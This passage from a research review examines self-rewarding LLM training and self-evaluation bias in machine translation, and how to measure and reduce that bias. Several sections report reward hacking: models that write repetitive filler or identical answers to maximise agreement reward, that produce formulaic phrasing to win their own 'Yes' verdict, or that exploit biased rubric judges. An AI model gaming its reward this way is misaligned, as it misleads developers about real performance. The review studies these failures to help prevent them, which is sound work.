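He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, call the general process behind the "tomcat" example sharpening. They studied rewards based on a model's confidence or on agreement among its answers. In their analysis, all such rewards push a model further towards what it already favours, which improves the model if its favoured answers are usually right and makes it worse if they are usually wrong. In their experiments, performance under every method rose and then fell, and when it fell depended mostly on the model's initial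 tendencies, not on the details of the method.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives theoretical guarantees for repeated self-reward, but it uses the log-probability of an answer as the reward, so the guarantees do not directly apply to a model prompted to act as a judge.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes a collapse in detail. The mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each problem and received a reward for each solution whose answer matched the most common one. On easier training problems, this worked about as well as training with the correct answers. When the model trained on DAPO, a set of 17,398 harder problems, its accuracy on separate tests peaked after 400 to 600 updates at about 75% of what training with correct answers eventually achieved. Accuracy then fell sharply while the reward rose.

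By then, the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Identical answers always agree, so this earned the maximum reward. When the researchers instead took the most common answers from the original model and kept them fixed, training remained stable and worked about as well.

The damage differs between training methods. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that a model trained on majority votes learned to insert a wrong but consistent final answer, but its reasoning and its performance on other tasks remained largely intact. Models trained on their own confidence concentrated their probability on a few words and became worse at programming and general knowledge.

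A collapse can also be hard to reverse. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a small Qwen model answered 64 multiple-choice questions with single letters. When rewarded for agreement, it mostly settled on one letter for all of them. In some runs, a bonus for variety that was strong enough to keep a varied model from collapsing was too weak to restore variety in a model that had already collapsed.

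A prompted verdict differs from agreement and confidence because it can in principle reject an answer that the model often gives. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used a reward much closer to SSR-Zero's. Qwen3-4B-Base solved school mathematics problems and was then asked "Is the answer correct?" about its own solutions. The reward was the log-probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward was based on the correct answers.

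When the researchers continued the training far beyond that point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, with repeated final answers and phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The model had learned to write text that made it more likely to answer "Yes" when judging its own solutions. Averaging its verdict with those of three other models did not help, but including the correct answer in 1% of the judging prompts largely prevented the collapse.

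Careful prompts may also delay or prevent a collapse. *RLSR* (2025) had Qwen2.5-7B judge its own solutions to Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and tried four judging prompts. The researchers found that self-assigned reward could diverge from true performance, and they had to make the prompt more explicit to stop the model from exploiting it. With the most robust prompt, the reward changed over training much as it did when a program scored the solutions. Likewise, He et al. found that a model checking its own solutions kept improving, without the collapse they saw with rewards based on confidence and agreement.

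A bias in the judge does harm only if the model learns to exploit it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with deliberately biased judges. When a judge favoured certain words or self-praise, its scores kept rising while scores without the bias stalled or fell. In two other settings the models did not exploit the bias, perhaps because they rarely produced the behaviour it rewarded. A translation model that almost never adds self-praise may therefore be unaffected by a judge's bias towards it, but a bias towards certain words may be easier to exploit because the model's wording varies with every sample.

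SSR-Zero declined only slightly. Its English–Chinese scores peaked after about 300 updates and then fell because the model began putting its translations in quotation marks. The self-assigned reward did not prevent this, although the two metrics penalised it. The run that added COMET to the reward did not have this problem. The batch size and number of sentences imply that the run lasted about 410 updates, which is roughly when Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked on hard problems. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, but SSR-Zero may have stopped before a serious collapse could occur. No published study seems to have continued self-rewarded translation training for much longer.

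### Rewards from outside the model

Most reinforcement learning for translation uses rewards from references or separate metrics. *PEGRL* is a useful contrast because it also uses GRPO. It trained a Qwen3 model for about 400 updates, and for each English sentence the model wrote eight translations and eight revisions of each. The reward for Finnish and Turkish was the sum of COMETKiwi and chrF++, so part of it depended on a human reference. The training data had only about 7,000 sentence pairs for Finnish and 6,000 for Turkish.

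The table compares the 8-billion-parameter model with DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger general-purpose model, on the English–Turkish test from WMT 2024.

| System | COMETKiwi | chrF++ | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 59.25 | 44.82 | 63.04 |
| Qwen3-8B after *PEGRL* | 68.14 | 48.04 | 73.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.13 | 56.21 | 77.84 |

Training improved all three scores, including XCOMET, which was not part of the reward. But the model caught up with DeepSeek only on COMETKiwi. It closed about 70% of the gap on XCOMET and less than 30% on chrF++. One explanation is that COMETKiwi cannot distinguish the two systems at this level of quality. Another is that the model learned to produce translations that COMETKiwi overrates. Deutsch and colleagues found similar overrating when they selected translations with a related metric.

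Shen and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to compare *PEGRL*'s translations with those of a model trained on the same rewards but without the revision step. Both judges preferred *PEGRL* in every language direction, though Gemini's margin ranged from 540 to 310 for Finnish to only 459 to 453 for Chinese–English. These comparisons support the value of the revision step, but they cannot show whether the two translation models had learned to exploit the metrics, because both were trained on them and no human annotators rated the translations.

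Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, provide a better check on exploitation. They trained two smaller translation models with rewards from COMETKiwi and LaBSE, neither of which needs a reference translation. LaBSE compares the meaning of the source and the translation. They then measured chrF++ against human references that the reward had not used. Scores improved for all 13 languages, by up to 5.03 points. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest and where the reward best distinguished between candidates, as GRPO's arithmetic would predict.

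An outside metric can therefore have its own blind spots, but it does not share all of the translator's errors, and it stays fixed while the translator changes. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a reward that involves no verdict. One model translates a sentence, translates the result back, and is rewarded for recovering the original words. This avoids leniency but, like Zhang and colleagues' check on whether the source can be recovered, it cannot catch the "tomcat" error. Developers can also combine a metric with a judge. According to *Remedy-R* (2025), Tencent, the company behind SSR-Zero, trained its Hunyuan-MT translator on a mixture of XCOMET scores and verdicts by DeepSeek-V3.

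## Tested ways to reduce self-evaluation bias

An outside metric can replace a model's verdicts during training, but many developers still want a language model to annotate translations, including some that it wrote. To reduce bias, they can combine the model with other judges, start a new conversation, hide who wrote the text, correct for a measured bias, or have people review the annotations. Researchers have tested all of these methods, though mostly on tasks other than translation or without separating the judge's own output from other text. No published test seems to have measured how well a model marks errors in its own translations before and after a remedy.

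### Combining different judges

Models gain more from an unrelated checker than from checking their own work, at least on problems with answers that can be verified. *Beyond Prompts* tested a similar idea for error annotation, using 600 English–Russian translations from 14 sources. Three professional linguists annotated each translation. The researchers treated two of the annotations as the standard and used the third to measure how closely a human expert matches it.

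In the best setup, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each annotated the errors in a translation, and Claude then merged the three lists.

| Annotator | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 44.3% | 46.8% | 0.455 |
| GPT-5.4, one pass | 46.2% | 51.5% | 0.487 |
| GPT-5.4, with a second pass that only adds errors | 40.5% | 58.4% | 0.478 |
| GPT-5.4, with a second pass that adds and edits | 46.3% | 52.2% | 0.491 |
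| Three runs of one model, merged | 45.9% | 57.0% | 0.508 |
| Three different models, merged | 45.8% | 60.3% | 0.521 |

A second pass by the same model hardly helped. Merging three runs of one model produced more than half of the gain from merging three different models, so part of that gain comes from repetition. However, Claude also merged the lists from those three runs, so a second model may have contributed to the result. The choice of merging model also mattered. When GPT-5.4 merged the three models' lists, F1 was 0.480, lower than GPT-5.4 achieved alone.

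These results support using several different judges, but they do not measure self-evaluation bias. In the second pass, GPT-5.4 reviewed its own annotations of other systems' translations, not its own translations. GPT-4.1, which the researchers also tested as an annotator, produced 19 of the translations in the data, but the paper gives no separate result for them, and 19 would be too few to show much.

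The benefit was smaller on other language pairs. Compared with GPT-5.4 alone, the three models raised F1 by 0.021 on Czech–German and 0.005 on English–German. They made almost no difference on Chinese–English, and lowered F1 by 0.012 on English–Italian and 0.022 on English–Chinese. Recall rose on all five pairs. In the data for the two pairs where F1 fell, human annotators had marked few errors, so many of the models' extra marks counted as false alarms.

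The models' lead over the human expert also depends on counting any overlap as a match. When partly overlapping spans get only partial credit, the expert's F1 is about 0.40, Gemini's is 0.396 and Claude's is 0.368.

For 10,000 translated segments, GPT-5.4 alone costs about $85 and the three-model setup about $1,720. One pass by a professional linguist costs about $48,920.

Pombal and colleagues measured self-preference in a panel of judges. They took a majority vote of five models from different families on prompts with instructions that a script can check. The vote was at least as accurate as each member's own verdicts and showed less self-preference, though some remained. Most of the benefit came from including accurate judges rather than from mixing families, so adding a weak model for variety may not help much.

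They also found less self-preference after removing the requirements that judges often disagreed on. In translation, a developer could have a person review the segments that judges disagree on instead of discarding them, since those segments may contain the errors that matter. Judges that agree can still be wrong, because several models can miss the same error.

### Starting a new conversation

Models often fail to correct an error in their own reply that they would correct in a user's message, so a natural remedy is to have a model review its work in a new conversation. *Cross-Context Review* tested this with Claude Opus 4.6. The model wrote 30 Korean texts (programs, technical tutorials and presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. It then reviewed them under four conditions.

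| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 0.286 |
| Original session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 0.271 |
| New session, text and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 0.238 |
| Original session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 0.217 |

A review in a new session was significantly better than a second review in the original session (p = 0.004), but not significantly better than a single review there (p = 0.26). The comparison with a single review matters most to a developer deciding where to run one check. In that comparison, the new session's small advantage came from precision. Its recall was slightly lower, but should have been higher if the original session had made Claude overlook errors.

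The evidence is weak for other reasons too. Claude reviewed in Korean in the original session and in English in the new ones, and the scoring program compared the reviews in both languages with Korean descriptions of the errors. The author also excluded one of the three runs of the single review, because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. With that run included, the new session would have been significantly better than all three alternatives.

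A new session is still a sensible default because the reviewer reads only about 5,000 tokens (word pieces), whereas the conversation that produced the text may contain more than 50,000. But a new session doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks. Testing with planted errors favours new sessions because Claude presumably knew the correct version of most of them.

### Hiding who wrote the text

The simplest way to hide authorship is to leave it out of the prompt, by asking for the errors in "this translation" instead of "your translation". Chae and colleagues found that such labels alone can change a judge's scores, but they note that nobody has established whether hiding authorship reliably removes the bias in other settings.

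A judge may still recognise its own wording. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to prevent this. Their judges compared pairs of answers to multiple-choice questions about long English passages, and each answer came with a short explanation. Another model replaced two words in the judge's own explanation with synonyms. The researchers looked at the pairs in which the judge's answer was wrong and the other was right.

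| Judge | Chose the correct answer, original wording | Chose the correct answer, two words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% |

All four judges improved, but three of them still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. The rewording probably did not make the answers worse, because human annotators who compared 500 pairs of original and altered answers saw no difference in quality. The alterations also affected a judge less when it evaluated two other models' answers.

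It is less clear that the judges improved because they no longer recognised their own answers. Their overall accuracy at identifying them fell by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Mistral, which improved most, had originally identified its own answer only 8% of the time.

The method can also make a judge less accurate when its own answer is right. Across all pairs with exactly one correct answer, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges tested but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 1.1 for Llama 4 Maverick. Some judges may have had little bias to remove. Roytburg and colleagues tested three judges on the same questions with their control for difficulty, and only Llama 4 Scout still favoured its own wrong answers, by 6.5 points.

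Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove all differences in style by having the judge paraphrase the other answer in its own words, but self-preference increased. With both answers in the same style, the judge apparently chose the one it agreed with, which was its own.

That result is the main reason to doubt that rewording will help much with translation. If a model has misunderstood the source, "He has a tomcat" and "He owns a male cat" will both look correct to it. Rewording also complicates error annotation because it changes the text the judge is supposed to mark. A synonym can introduce a new error or remove an old one, and a developer must then match the judge's marks to the original words. Rewording makes more sense when a judge only has to choose between two translations.

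### Measuring the bias and correcting it

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimate self-preference without human annotation. Twenty models answered 100 general requests in English. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equally good one. A choice counted only if the model made it with the answers shown in both orders.

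The baseline comes from pairs of equally good answers by two other models, one of which the researchers designate in advance as the target. They define

bias = share of pairs in which the judge chooses its own answer − share of pairs in which it chooses the target

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and the target in 43.4%, so its bias was 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% and the target in 42.2%, for a bias of −0.229. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, and nine significantly favoured other models' answers. Lowering the scores that every model gives its own work would therefore make about half of these judges less fair.

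The baseline corrects for less than the paper suggests. By definition, the set of comparison pairs includes each pair twice, with each answer as the target once. A judge that gives the same verdict in both orders will therefore choose the target exactly half the time, regardless of its preferences. The baseline adjusts for judges that change their verdict with the order, but not for a general preference, such as one for long answers. If a judge favors long answers and also writes them, that preference will count as self-preference. Comparing the judge's choices with other judges' choices on the same pairs, as Awuni and colleagues did, would correct for this better.

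The method also depends on how well two models can identify equally good answers. In a test on deliberately difficult pairs, their classification matched that of human experts 79.8% of the time. The scoring cost $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human annotation.

To reduce the bias, Yang and colleagues asked judges to choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority of the five choices. They tried this on four models with a strong preference for their own answers. The bias fell by 31.5% on average, but most of that came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction for the other three was less than 20%. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first did not reliably help, and sometimes slightly increased the bias.

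Error annotation already divides the judgment into parts, because the annotator looks for particular kinds of error in particular places. It may therefore have some of this benefit already, so adding separate questions about accuracy and fluency may help less than it did for general answers.

### Having people review the marks

People also tend not to change their own earlier work. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, a Google study, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators to review existing error annotations of news translations. The reviewers could delete, change or add annotations. They did not know whether the existing ones were their own, another translator's or an automatic system's.

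| Source of the first annotation | Errors kept unchanged | New errors added, relative to the first annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Same person | 81–83% | 30–41% |
| Another person | 62–67% | 55–59% |
| Automatic system | about 48% | 174–202% |

(The ranges cover Chinese–English and English–German.) Reviewers changed their own annotations least, but this is not necessarily bias. Someone who applies the same standard twice will mostly agree with their first decision, even if they don't recognise it as their own. The reviewers also found many errors they had missed the first time.

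Review made the annotations more consistent. Character-based F1 between different people's annotations rose from 0.31–0.35 before review to 0.36–0.39 after both sets were reviewed. In three of four comparisons, agreement rose more when another person reviewed one set than when the original annotator reviewed the other.

Starting from automatic annotations also improved the results and took 2% to 12% less time than annotating from scratch. This approach could suit a model that is lenient on its own translations, because such a model mainly misses errors, and reviewers add many missing ones. The automatic annotations came from a GPT-4-based system and a fine-tuned Gemini model, so annotations from a weaker model might not help.

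Reviewers can also trust existing marks too much. The researchers planted false major errors in one document per language pair, and reviewers kept 13% of them in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. One reviewer kept 79%. In a smaller test in *Beyond Prompts*, experts who saw the three-model system's reports went from 5.6 to 7.0 marks per segment, but the researchers did not check whether the new marks were correct. People whose annotations will be the standard for testing a judge should therefore not see its marks first, because their annotations will shift towards the judge's.

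### How to check a judge

A developer who must use a model to judge its own translations can measure the bias directly by combining methods from the studies above, though nobody has tested the combination.

1. Have the model and at least one other system of similar quality translate the same texts, in the language pair and subject area that matter.
2. Ask professional annotators to mark the errors in both sets, without knowing which system wrote which translation. A second round of annotation on part of the sample will show how far people agree.
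3. Have the model annotate both sets in new conversations, with the same prompt and no mention of the author.
4. Give the same task to a second judge of similar ability that is unrelated to either translator.
5. Compare each judge's recall on the two sets.

The second judge shows how much harder the model's own errors are to find. The estimate is

self-evaluation bias = (model's recall on others' errors − its recall on its own) − (second judge's recall on others' errors − its recall on the model's errors)

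For the invented example near the start, this gives 10 percentage points. The other translator should not serve as the second judge, because if it also overlooks its own errors, its gap will shrink and the first model will look more biased than it is.

Recall on major errors needs to be calculated separately. Models miss minor errors more often than major ones, so a translator that makes mostly minor errors could otherwise seem bad at evaluating its own translations.

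The sample has to be fairly large. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true recall rates on the two sets, then an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about

n = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

errors in each set. For recall rates of 65% and 50%, that is about 170 errors. The experts in *Beyond Prompts* marked roughly one major error per segment, so 170 segments from each system might be enough, at a cost of about $1,700 for one round of annotation at that study's prices. A translator that makes a major error in one segment out of five would need about 850. Errors in the same segment are not independent, and subtracting the second judge's gap adds further noise, so these numbers are minimums.

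The average score can be right even when the model marks the wrong text. Suppose people find 20 major errors in a set of translations. The model also marks 20, but only 8 of its marks are real errors. Its total penalty matches the human one, although it has missed 12 errors. The developer therefore also needs the rate of false alarms, meaning marks on text that the human annotators considered correct.

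| Result on the model's own translations, relative to the second judge | Likely explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Lower recall and fewer false alarms | A higher threshold for reporting errors | A stricter prompt |
| Lower recall and as many false alarms | Poorer discrimination | A different judge |
| Similar recall, but scores too high | Severities set too low | Adjusting the scores |
| No clear difference | Little bias, or too small a sample | Keeping the judge, with occasional human checks |

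Adjusting the scores makes comparisons between systems fairer but does not recover missed errors. A stricter prompt may just produce more false alarms, so it needs a new test on different segments. The check needs repeating when the model, the prompt or the language pair changes.
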